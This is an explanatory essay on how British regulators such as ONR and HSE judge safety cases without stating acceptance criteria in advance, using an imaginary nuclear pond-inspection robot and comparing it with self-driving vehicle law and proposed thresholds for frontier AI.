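# Building safety cases when regulators will not state acceptance criteria in advance

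## Safety cases and what an acceptance criterion fixes

A company has built a robot to survey a pond on a British nuclear site, where spent reactor fuel is stored under more than ten metres of water. The robot steers itself, partly using software trained on example images to recognise what its camera sees. Before it can start work, the site's operator needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, will judge whether the case is adequate. They have published a great deal about how they reach such judgements, but they will not tell the company beforehand how many trials, or what kind of proof, would be enough for this robot.

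The robot is imaginary, much like one that Anderson and Dennis (2023) devised in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* because no suitable real deployment was available. They noted that a safety case for AI on a nuclear site can look difficult or even impossible to build. British operators also write safety cases for railways, offshore platforms, chemical works and military equipment, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar question about what would count as safe enough. In each field, somebody has to set an acceptance criterion, the standard a safety case must meet before the regulator accepts it. Regulators, engineers and developers disagree about whether the regulator should commit to one before the developer does the work.

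### Who writes a safety case and how it is built

The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk. On a nuclear site this is usually the site licensee, and in an ordinary workplace it is the employer. So the firm that built the robot is often not the one the regulator holds to account. That firm supplies the machine and much of the evidence, but the licensee has to understand the argument well enough to run the site by it.

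ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide issued to its inspectors in June 2026, describes the dutyholder as the owner and main user of a safety case. The plant's operators and maintenance staff, their managers, and the engineers who keep the case up to date all need to be able to read it. It must also withstand independent review, which may include an inspector's. ONR expects little more than a statement of intent and principles at the early design stage, but fully developed arguments and evidence by the time the plant operates. A developer therefore makes many of its expensive choices before it has developed most of the arguments and evidence to support them.

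Most British safety cases use some version of the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) layout. A claim is an assertion about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, calculations or operating records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, point out that the claim everyone wants to make, that the system is adequately safe, is too vague for any evidence to support or refute directly. The writer has to keep breaking it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to test.

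ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a talk to a nuclear robotics workshop in Manchester, contains a simplified example. A crane, which an operator controls by hand, lifts radioactive waste out of an old silo. Hydrogen can collect in the waste, and if the grab digs a crater it may release a lot of gas at once, which could ignite and breach the containment. The top claim is that the licensee has reduced this risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Three smaller claims support it:

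- There are enough independent layers of protection. The silo has passive ventilation, a supply of argon to keep the atmosphere inert, and a programmable limiter that stops the grab from going too deep.
- The quality of each layer matches its importance. Ventilation does the most work, so it belongs in Class 1, the most demanding grade of equipment. Argon goes in Class 2 and the limiter in Class 3.
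- Each layer is good enough for its class.

For the limiter, the argument for the last of these claims has two legs. The first is that the makers developed the device to a recognised standard, and the second is that other people then checked the finished product. The evidence for the first leg is a set of development records and tests that trace back to the original specification. The evidence for the second is an independent analysis of the source code, independent tests that reveal no dangerous failures, and a study of the ways the hardware could break.

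### Risk and evidence as separate criteria

In ONR's scheme, a Class 3 protective device may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when needed. For Class 1, the range is one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. These figures are part of the risk criterion, the part of an acceptance criterion that fixes how much risk is tolerable. It might be a failure rate, a radiation dose or a yearly chance of death. The other part is the evidence criterion, which fixes what proof is enough to show that the system meets the risk criterion.

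Suppose the limiter must fail no more than once in a hundred demands, and the developer wants to show this by testing alone. A device that failed exactly that often would get through 299 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), so 299 clean trials in a row support the figure with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 459. At the strict end of Class 1, one failure in 100,000, even 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean trials. A regulator that states only "one in a hundred" leaves open which confidence level it requires, whether trials in a test tank count the same as trials in the real pond, and whether a good analysis of the code can replace some of the trials. The evidence criterion covers all of these questions, and for a new kind of machine it may be most of the work.

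British nuclear regulation states risk criteria but leaves the evidence for meeting them largely open. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats a yearly risk of death from radiation accidents on a site as unacceptable for a person there if it is above 1 in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Below that lower level, inspectors will generally not press for more. The same figures apply to a person off the site. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the two levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Apart from some dose limits set by law, these targets are guidance for inspectors, and a dutyholder that meets them may still have to do more.

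The guidance is much looser on proof. ONR wants the quality of evidence to match the size of the risk and the complexity of the case, and it tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. The two legs of the crane example give a developer of ordinary software a fair idea of what to collect, but they help less with the pond robot. Reading an image classifier's source code reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. The company therefore knows the target but has to work out for itself what would persuade an inspector that the robot meets it.

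### Goals, rules and good practice

A regulator can also leave both parts open, and much of British safety law works that way. Under prescriptive regulation, lawmakers specify in detail what the regulated party must do, such as stay below a set dose, fit a particular device or consult a particular person. Under goal-setting regulation, they specify what the party must achieve and let it choose how. Real regimes mix the two. The legal dose limits are prescriptive, while most of the 36 conditions in a nuclear site licence set goals, as ONR reminds its inspectors.

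The central British goal, from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, is to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The dutyholder must go on reducing a risk until further reduction would take effort and expense grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Because the disproportion must be gross, the test favours safety. *ALARP "at a glance"*, an explanation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most British workplaces, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

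Between those extremes there is no agreed multiplier. The nearest thing to one in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* is a suggestion that John Locke, a former head of HSE, made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public a factor of about two where the risk was low and around ten where it was higher. If an extra sensor on the robot would prevent injuries to workers that analysts value at £100,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse the operator from fitting it at any price above £100,000. With a factor of three, the operator would have to fit it at any price up to £300,000. But the courts have never endorsed such a factor, and ONR has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, so it judges case by case.

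An employer that puts a new kind of mobile robot in a warehouse has neither a risk criterion nor an evidence criterion to work to. The employer owes the ALARP duty, which HSE enforces. The duty contains no figure for tolerable risk, because the level that passes depends on what the next safety measure would cost. British regulators sort risks into broad bands of tolerability, but the duty applies in every band, so a low risk does not by itself discharge it. The required evidence is not fixed either. HSE says that common sense or professional judgement will do in many cases, but that new technology with serious potential consequences may call for a formal cost-benefit analysis, which is only one consideration among several.

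Most employers never notice the gap, because relevant good practice fills it. The term covers the established standards and methods that a regulator accepts as the normal way to meet a goal-setting duty. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight a court would probably give them, from officially approved codes of practice, through the regulator's own guidance and other written standards, to unwritten industry practice. A dutyholder may depart from good practice if it controls the risk at least as well by other means. A dutyholder that follows good practice can usually expect the regulator to agree, without any calculation, that the risk is ALARP. Good practice therefore settles both questions, because it embodies an earlier judgement that risks under these controls are low enough, and showing that the controls are in place is normally enough proof.

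It does so only for situations that resemble earlier ones. ONR calls good practice "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances", where it is usually just the starting point for a more detailed demonstration. HSE likewise wants the dutyholder to follow any existing good practice, then return to first principles and ask what more it could do and whether the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. The company with the pond robot is in this position.

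### Why a regulator stays silent

A regulator can have quite different reasons for not stating acceptance criteria, and these call for different responses. The developer can't tell from the silence alone which reason applies.

One reason regulators do not state acceptance criteria in advance is legal. Under the 1949 judgment, defendants must "discharge the onus on them", and ONR holds that regulating by design rules would take some of the responsibility for safety away from the dutyholder. A regulator with this view would decline to publish a list of sufficient evidence even if it had a good one, because it wants the party that creates the risk to think the risk through. With familiar equipment, the dutyholder can meet this burden easily by pointing to what everybody else does. The same legal rule demands far more with a new machine, because the dutyholder has to justify both the level of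 risk and the method of proof from the ground up.

A regulator may also not yet know what its criteria should be. In the 2026 edition of its guide, ONR asks dutyholders to be open about any use of AI in drafting or analysing a safety case, but it describes these as "initial expectations" until it revises its main assessment principles. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, ONR expected a pilot regulatory sandbox to help it develop guidance and relevant good practice for AI. (A regulatory sandbox is a structured exercise in which regulators and developers work through a proposed use without making a formal decision.) Outside the nuclear industry, Simon Smith, in the University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022), listed how the idea of a safety case applies to autonomous systems among the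 questions that still needed answers, and presented the ability to set thresholds of acceptability with confidence as a hope for the future.

Regulators are silent in this way because the technology is new. A regulator learns what adequate evidence looks like mainly by watching machines in use, but it hesitates to allow their use until it has that evidence. To get around this, Cain (2024), in *Regulating AI for nuclear security*, a presentation for ONR, recommended that sites phase in AI systems with potentially significant consequences, so that confidence and experience build up together. The first applicants still bear much of the burden of educating the regulator.

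A regulator may also have a fairly good idea of what would pass but not disclose it, so that it remains free to decide later. ONR (2026) reports the findings of a sandbox on AI in which more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four examples from the industry. ONR said that the findings were not a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team would make any future decisions. Similarly, ONR's guidance allows individual inspectors to help a dutyholder understand its obligations but requires them to form their own judgement in the end. An inspector who had told a company what would pass would later be assessing a case built on the inspector's own advice. A regulator is most likely to regret early statements about an unfamiliar machine, but these are also the most useful to a developer, who has no precedents to consult.

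These reasons can coincide, and ONR's publications contain traces of all three. What would end a regulator's silence depends on the reason for it. Trials and sandboxes can give a regulator knowledge it lacks, but they don't help if it is silent because of the legal burden of proof. A regulator that wants to protect its independence might speak earlier if it had a procedure for giving advice without prejudging the case.

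Ignorance about a technology also affects a regulator's ability to specify evidence more than its ability to set a tolerable level of risk. HSE set out its approach to the tolerable risk from nuclear power stations in 1992, long before anyone proposed putting a neural network in a storage pond, and a death caused by a robot counts as much as one caused by a crane. But a regulator may not know how anyone could show that the robot's contribution to the risk is small enough.

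## The view that regulators should set goals and leave the proof to the developer

ONR and HSE both regard leaving acceptance criteria open as a strength of British safety law, which has taken this approach since before most of the technology it now covers existed. They think a regulator should hold everyone to a general goal, publish what its inspectors usually look for, and make whoever creates a risk prove that they have met the goal.

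### From the Robens report to the 1974 Act

In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. That law then comprised nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations, many of them written for one trade, machine or substance. The committee reported in 1972 that there was too much law. Few people could master it, parts were always out of date, and its bulk encouraged managers and workers to think of safety as the inspectors' job. The committee wanted the people who create risks and the people who work with those risks to bear the main responsibility for safety.

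Parliament adopted much of this in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees, and must not expose other people to risks, "so far as is reasonably practicable". (Inspectors treat this phrase and ALARP as the same test.) The duty applies to bakeries and nuclear power stations alike. In a prosecution, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Employers may therefore choose their own methods, but must be able to defend them. In its current policy statement on AI, HSE still says the law's central principle is that those who create risks are "best placed to manage and control that risk".

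ONR applies the same principle to the safety case. In a July 2026 consultation on new guidance, it described safety cases as "primarily intended for operators, not regulators" (ONR, 2026). If ONR published a list of sufficient evidence, the licensee would be tempted to write its safety case to satisfy the list, leaving its crane drivers and their managers to search for what they need.

Many licensees seem to have written their safety cases for the inspector anyway. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the guide it issued to inspectors in June should help dutyholders return to practical documents they use to run the plant, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". ONR had never given them a list of the evidence that would be sufficient, so keeping the criteria open was not enough to stop them writing for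 the inspector.

### What ONR does state

ONR publishes a good deal in advance. Its main text is *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a 225-page document that inspectors use to judge safety cases. Between July and September 2026, ONR consulted on a draft replacement about half as long, and it aims to publish the final text by the end of the year.

Most of the principles in ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) are general. For example, a facility should have several independent barriers against an accident, and the dutyholder should identify uncertainties and allow for them with cautious assumptions. Apart from the few that restate legal requirements, the principles are guidance, and a dutyholder may depart from them, as from other good practice, if the outcome is equally safe. Inspectors decide which principles apply to a given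 case, and ONR tells them to look for an overall balance of safety rather than insist rigidly on each one.

In the draft, the upper of ONR's two risk levels is the "basic safety level" and the lower is the "regulatory focus level". For a single accident that irradiates somebody on the site, both levels depend on the dose in millisieverts (mSv). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.

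| Dose to a person on the site | Unacceptable if more frequent than | No further improvements sought if rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2–20 mSv | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 20–200 mSv | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 200–2,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Over 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |

Suppose a fault in the pond robot could give a worker a dose of 50 mSv. ONR would find the fault unacceptable if it were expected more than once a century, and would not press for improvements if a "credible" estimate put it at less than once in 10,000 years. ONR does not define what makes an estimate credible for a robot that steers using an image classifier.

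Because the levels are only guidance, a dutyholder may use different measures of risk. An old plant whose risk is above the basic safety level may keep running for a time if the dutyholder shows that it cannot reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to do so later.

The figures can also change. For normal operation, ONR proposes to raise the lower level from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for site employees who do not work directly with radiation, and from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv for people off the site. It intends to update the framework again after a government panel on tolerable risk has reported, which may take a while. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the government's promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

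Between the two levels, the "grossly disproportionate" test determines what the dutyholder must do. Suppose 20 people work around the pond during the robot's ten-year life, and the licensee estimates that robot faults expose each of them to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.002 (20 × 10 ÷ 100,000). The licensee could fit a guard, a simple device independent of the autonomous controller that prevents or limits harm if the controller fails. The guard would cost £50,000 and remove 90% of the risk. If analysts value the prevention of a death at £2 million, the guard's benefit is worth £3,600 (90% × 0.002 × £2 million). The cost is about 14 times the benefit, far more than the factor of three that John Locke suggested for risks to workers, so the licensee has a good argument for leaving the guard out.

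Now suppose an inspector finds that the robot's trials were too few to support that estimate, and that the lowest figure the licensee can defend is 1 in 20,000. The guard is then worth £18,000 and costs about 2.8 times that. An ordinary cost-benefit test would still reject it, but under Locke's factor the licensee must fit it. The robot is the same in each case and both estimates lie between ONR's two levels for individual risk (1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million), so the answer changes because the evidence is weaker. An inspector would not decide by arithmetic alone, though. If other sites normally fitted such guards, that good practice would usually outweigh the ratio.

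### The arguments for leaving the proof open

Detailed rules go out of date, as the Robens committee found. In revising its principles, ONR has recently dropped the separate ones for graphite in advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design, because it wants principles that fit any technology. It has also replaced the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", since programmable chips now do some of the work of software. If Parliament had written such details into a statute, changing them could have taken years. But ONR keeps its principles in guidance, and its consultation on new dose levels took less than eight weeks. Criteria in guidance can age too, but a regulator can replace them fairly quickly. The risk of rules going out of date is therefore a good argument against detailed legislation, but a weaker one against stating criteria at all.

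Defenders of open criteria also worry that developers will stop at whatever threshold the regulator publishes. British nuclear regulators seem to share this worry, judging by how they have renamed their numerical criteria. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier revision, records that "basic safety limits" became "basic safety levels" and that all the criteria without legal force became "targets". In 2026 ONR proposed to call the targets "risk indicators", and it now stresses that the lower levels "are not targets for dutyholders", which suggests that some dutyholders had been aiming at them. The legal duty continues below the lower level, but a dutyholder has less reason to keep reducing risk if it knows that inspectors will stop asking there.

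British companies may be more likely to prove too much than too little. A company that does not know what will satisfy an inspector has a reason to include everything it can think of. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report for the government, blamed high costs and delay partly on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success, and partly on people who use complex procedures to protect themselves. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

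The taskforce nevertheless wanted nuclear regulation to become more open. ONR's summary, published alongside Wangmo's article, gives the aim of reviewing the guidance as a "genuinely non-prescriptive regulatory system". Supporters of open criteria can answer that the trouble came from inspectors and companies treating guidance as rules. ONR appears to agree, at least in part. According to its *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), a new policy team is holding workshops to clear up misunderstandings about relevant good practice. If this diagnosis is right, though, it also shows that companies so badly want something definite to work to that they will turn guidance into rules if they have none.

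The third argument is that developers know how their machine works, where it has failed in trials and which tests would be informative, while an inspector writing criteria beforehand would have to guess. ONR's experience with its AI sandbox supports this. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) attributes much of the project's success to real examples from industry that detailed how the system would operate and what the human operator would do.

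On a nuclear site, however, no single party has all of this knowledge. The supplier knows how it trained the pond robot's classifier, and the licensee knows how murky the water gets and what lies at the bottom. The law puts the duty on the licensee, which may have bought a system it cannot fully examine. The sandbox participants recognised this difficulty, and their findings covered both the licensee's technical competence and its management of suppliers. The principle that those who create a risk know best works for an autonomous robot only if the licensee can get what it needs from the supplier.

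A goal also covers technology that nobody foresaw, which is probably the strongest argument for this view. Parliament was not thinking about image classifiers in storage ponds in 1974, but HSE can say that the Act applies "regardless of the technology being used". An employer that introduces an AI system therefore has to assess and reduce the risk from the first day, without waiting for new legislation. A rule that a trained operator must hold the controls would have made an autonomous robot illegal however safe it was, and a rule about a particular kind of crane might not have covered the robot at all.

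ONR concluded in April 2026 that Britain's goal-setting framework can accommodate AI better than rules-based regimes, in which "legislation, standards and guidance often need time to mature". The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from a sandbox that covered two uses of AI, reading X-ray images of welds and characterising radioactive waste. In both, the software had a single task and did not keep learning after training. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing framework, but it left open whether either system would meet the requirements once designed in detail. It did not assess the same systems under a rules-based regime, and it was judging its own framework.

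*Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell, 2019) had earlier compared nuclear, aviation, maritime and automotive regulation and found that ONR's goals did not appear to be holding robots back. It still recommended that ONR help develop guidance classifying robots more prescriptively by their degree of autonomy, much as the British maritime sector had proposed.

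In the same report, ONR accepts that there may be no consensus yet on how to assure an AI system, which is a problem under goal-setting regimes too. Under a rules-based regime, the developer may have to wait for the rule. In Britain, the developer can apply at once, but has no established good practice to point to. Being able to apply at once mainly helps developers with enough money and patience to go first.

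### Whether good practice favours old designs

As benchmarks for AI develop, HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel" and employers manage it like any other risk. Employers could then rely on relevant good practice for a warehouse robot, as they already do for a forklift truck, and few would have to argue from first principles.

The main objection to open criteria is that a new design may never be approved. Good practice is based on what has worked, so a new design can never have as much supporting evidence as an old one. A developer needs operating experience to win approval but cannot gain that experience without approval. The law does not favor a conventional crane over a robot, but proving the robot safe costs far more. This may be true even if the robot is the safer choice, for instance because it keeps people away from radiation.

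The regulators reply that good practice forms through use. ONR says new techniques "may, in time, become good practices", and until then a licensee can add protective measures during commissioning and early operation. ONR adds that good practice is a regulatory concept and not part of the law, so its absence does not bar a new design. Under a policy ONR published in September 2026, inspectors may also draw on practice from other industries, such as manufacturing, where a machine that is new to a nuclear site may already be familiar.

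How well this reply works depends on how many similar machines there are and how often they face the situation that matters. Suppose a licensee wants to use operating experience to show that the robot's software fails at most once in 100 demands to stop the robot short of the fuel racks. As with the crane's limiter, 95% confidence requires 299 consecutive demands without a failure. At about one demand a week, a single robot would take nearly six years to reach that number, while ten identical robots in ten similar ponds would take about seven months. If the developer retrains the software halfway through, the earlier demands may no longer count.

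The reply is therefore fairly convincing for much of what HSE regulates, where employers may run thousands of nearly identical robots in similar warehouses. It is much less convincing for old nuclear facilities, many of which are one of a kind. In April 2026 ONR could still find only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations anywhere, particularly for functions related to safety. Borrowing from other industries helps mainly with method. During the sandbox, participants studied a method for assuring machine learning that came from work on vehicles. A nuclear licensee can use such a method to organise its evidence, but it can infer little from a good road record about how a camera will perform in a cloudy pond.

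Experience can also mislead. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had carried passengers for about 20 months when one broke up in the air in January 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. The early flights were evidence, but not about a fault that took many flights to develop. A robot's camera and motors also wear out, even though its classifier's software does not, and the images can gradually become different from those the classifier was trained on.

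Extra protection at the start is the more promising part of the regulators' reply, because it breaks the circle. If a guard can prevent the serious accidents by itself, the licensee can rest its first safety case on the guard, for which conventional evidence exists. The robot can then start work, and the licensee can learn about how often the controller fails by recording when the guard has to step in. However, the licensee has to buy a guard as well as an autonomous system, and it gets little credit for the autonomous system until the record is long enough. For some uses of AI, such as advising an operator on how to classify waste, there may be no simple device that could catch a mistake.

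Neither regulator is relying on operating experience alone. HSE is helping to write international standards, working with industry on AI-guided pesticide sprayers, and planning new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. Each standard or guide will give developers a slightly better idea of what is likely to be enough before they have built up operating experience of their own.

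## The view that the regulator should say in advance what is enough

HSE's standards and guidance will take years to arrive, but a developer with a robot to sell has to decide now how much to spend on it. Many people therefore want a regulator that will judge a safety case to publish beforehand how much risk it will tolerate and what proof it will accept.

### What stated criteria would achieve

The simplest argument for this view is that developers need to know what their evidence will cost. Suppose one trial of the pond robot costs £200 in a test tank and £5,000 in the real pond, where staff need radiation protection and other work has to stop. If ONR will accept 299 failure-free trials in the tank, the evidence costs about £60,000. If it wants 459 in the pond, for 99% confidence, the cost is nearly £2.3 million. Either could be a sensible way to show that the robot fails no more than once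 in 100 demands. A developer that cannot tell its investors which figure to expect may drop the project, even if ONR would have accepted the cheaper trials.

Stated criteria also help a regulator treat like cases alike. Without them, two licensees could bring the same robot to two inspectors and get different answers, since each inspector has to form an independent judgement. With a published criterion, the disappointed licensee could at least point out that it had been applied differently in the other case. The regulator would still need judgement, because some ponds are murkier than others, but it would have to say which differences between cases matter.

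People who live near the site bear some of the risk but take no part in the discussions between licensee and inspector. They can learn from ONR's published risk levels what it regards as unacceptable, but not how strong the evidence for a low risk must be. An inspector who accepts weak evidence may be accepting more risk on their behalf than they would expect from the published figures.

The last argument is that if no criterion is set in advance, a developer can choose one that fits its results. Suppose the pond robot fails one time in 100, so its chance of 299 clean trials is only 5%, and the developer blames the lighting and starts again whenever a run goes wrong. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The developer may sincerely believe each excuse. A criterion fixed before the first trial would settle which runs count. But the developer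 could write that criterion itself and lodge it with the regulator before testing starts, so this argument doesn't require the regulator to write it.

### What regulators would have to supply

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations. By that definition, nobody can certify an autonomous machine until somebody has written regulations that apply to it.

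Fisher and colleagues counted nearly 900 standards for the car industry from the International Organization for Standardization alone, and more than 400 for health. But most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy, or about the uncertain conditions in which autonomy is most useful and most dangerous. Someone also has to turn a standard's prose into precise properties before engineers can use software tools to check a system's behaviour against it.

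To make that task manageable, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers and consider how to certify each one. The lowest layer handles immediate reactions, such as steering and avoiding collisions. The middle layer follows explicit rules, and the top layer applies general principles when those rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

For the pond robot, a regulator working this way would need to supply something different for each layer. The reaction layer needs numerical limits, such as a top speed and a minimum distance from the fuel racks. The rule layer needs a complete list of operating rules, such as that the robot must leave the area when the crane moves. For the top layer, the regulator has to settle priorities, such as whether the robot may leave its permitted area if that is the only way to avoid hitting a rack.

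People disagree about such priorities, which is a reason for the regulator to state them. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds to avoid an accident. They argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know both what a system did and why. When they wrote, German law did not allow a driver to break the speed limit even to save a life. A developer could not have inferred that rule from the general goal of safety.

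Numerical limits would help, and they are the easiest part for a regulator to write. But a rule to stay one metre from the racks works only if the robot can recognise a rack in cloudy water. The regulator would still have to decide how good the image classifier must be and how the developer should show it, so a limit on behaviour can leave the hardest part of the evidence criterion undefined.

### The statutory standard for self-driving vehicles

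Parliament has tried a different approach for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers decide whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. When they judge whether it can drive itself safely, they must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act does not contain the principles, but it says they must aim for two things: authorised vehicles should reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

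This risk criterion has no number, but it still sets a real requirement. A vehicle that merely matched the average driver would fall short, because the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Members of the public can understand the standard and object to it more easily than they could a failure rate per demand. Because the wording is in an Act, a minister cannot quietly relax it.

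The Act leaves much to the Statement. Nobody keeps accident statistics for careful and competent drivers as a separate group, so somebody has to estimate how often they crash. The comparison might cover deaths, injuries or all collisions, and might apply to each type of road or to all of them together. The Act also does not specify how much evidence a developer must have before authorisation.

That last gap is large. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or roughly five deaths per billion miles. A developer relying on mileage alone would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does no worse. A trial fleet of 200 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 60 years to drive that far. In practice the safety case has to rest on simulation, less serious collisions and engineering analysis,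 and somebody must decide how much weight to give each.

The Department for Transport took evidence on the Statement in the summer of 2025, when it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Although Parliament had settled the aim in 2024, developers faced a wait of years for the detail they needed most. The Act helps the public see what Parliament wants more than it helps an engineer plan a test programme.

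### The demand for thresholds in frontier AI

British MPs now want something similar for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined the harms and levels of risk that Britain will accept. The MPs think the government should decide this, drawing on expert research and answering to Parliament.

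Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. As the committee points out, that cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee also found that there is no power to stop a release. Such a power would help only partly, because the institute and the developer would still have no agreed threshold for judging whether the model was too dangerous.

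The committee also wants the government to close the fifth gap it identified, the lack of safety evidence before release. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A nuclear licensee can withdraw a robot if something goes wrong, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so it has to produce the evidence before release. The two gaps also depend on each other. If developers must submit evidence but nobody has set a threshold, each developer will choose the claim that its evidence supports.

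The committee still sees a role for goals, however. One of the five approaches it thinks may be necessary is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, much like the general duty in the 1974 Act. It also wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes. A general duty could cover unforeseen dangers, while thresholds deal with the known ones. That combination seems sensible, though the committee cannot require the government to adopt any of it.

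An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes further towards prescriptive regulation. It follows the example of the Department of Energy, which sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories would set similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. The proposal argues that without these levels, regulators cannot set requirements and courts have less basis for deciding who is liable.

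The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because officials can work out a nuclear facility's hazard largely from the amount and form of its radioactive material, but nobody has an equally good way to measure how dangerous a model is. Six months may be enough to define some hazard levels, but probably not to find measurements for assigning each model to the right one.

### When a measure is easy to game

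People judged by a fixed measure are tempted to improve the score instead of what it is meant to measure. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long made this criticism of benchmarks for driverless cars. For years California required companies to report each "disengagement", when the test driver took over from the software, and journalists ranked the companies by how rarely it happened. Koopman objected that a company could improve its score by encouraging its drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous.

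In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman also argued that being safer than a human driver on average is not enough. Suppose human drivers would have killed 100 people on certain roads, 25 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars kill 80, of whom 40 are pedestrians. The cars pass the test because they kill 20% fewer people overall, but they kill 60% more pedestrians. The total leaves out who is killed, which most people would care about. The British aim of safer roads overall has the same weakness unless the Statement adds protection for particular groups.

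A dispute between two leading AI developers in late 2026 involved both problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

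Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

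OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to make developers show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argue shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. That is a further argument for stated criteria, since a developer loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

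A perplexity limit would therefore determine when a developer must produce a safety case, but not what the case must show. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, even just to decide when a safety case is required.

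First, loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, when developers later reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a tight limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

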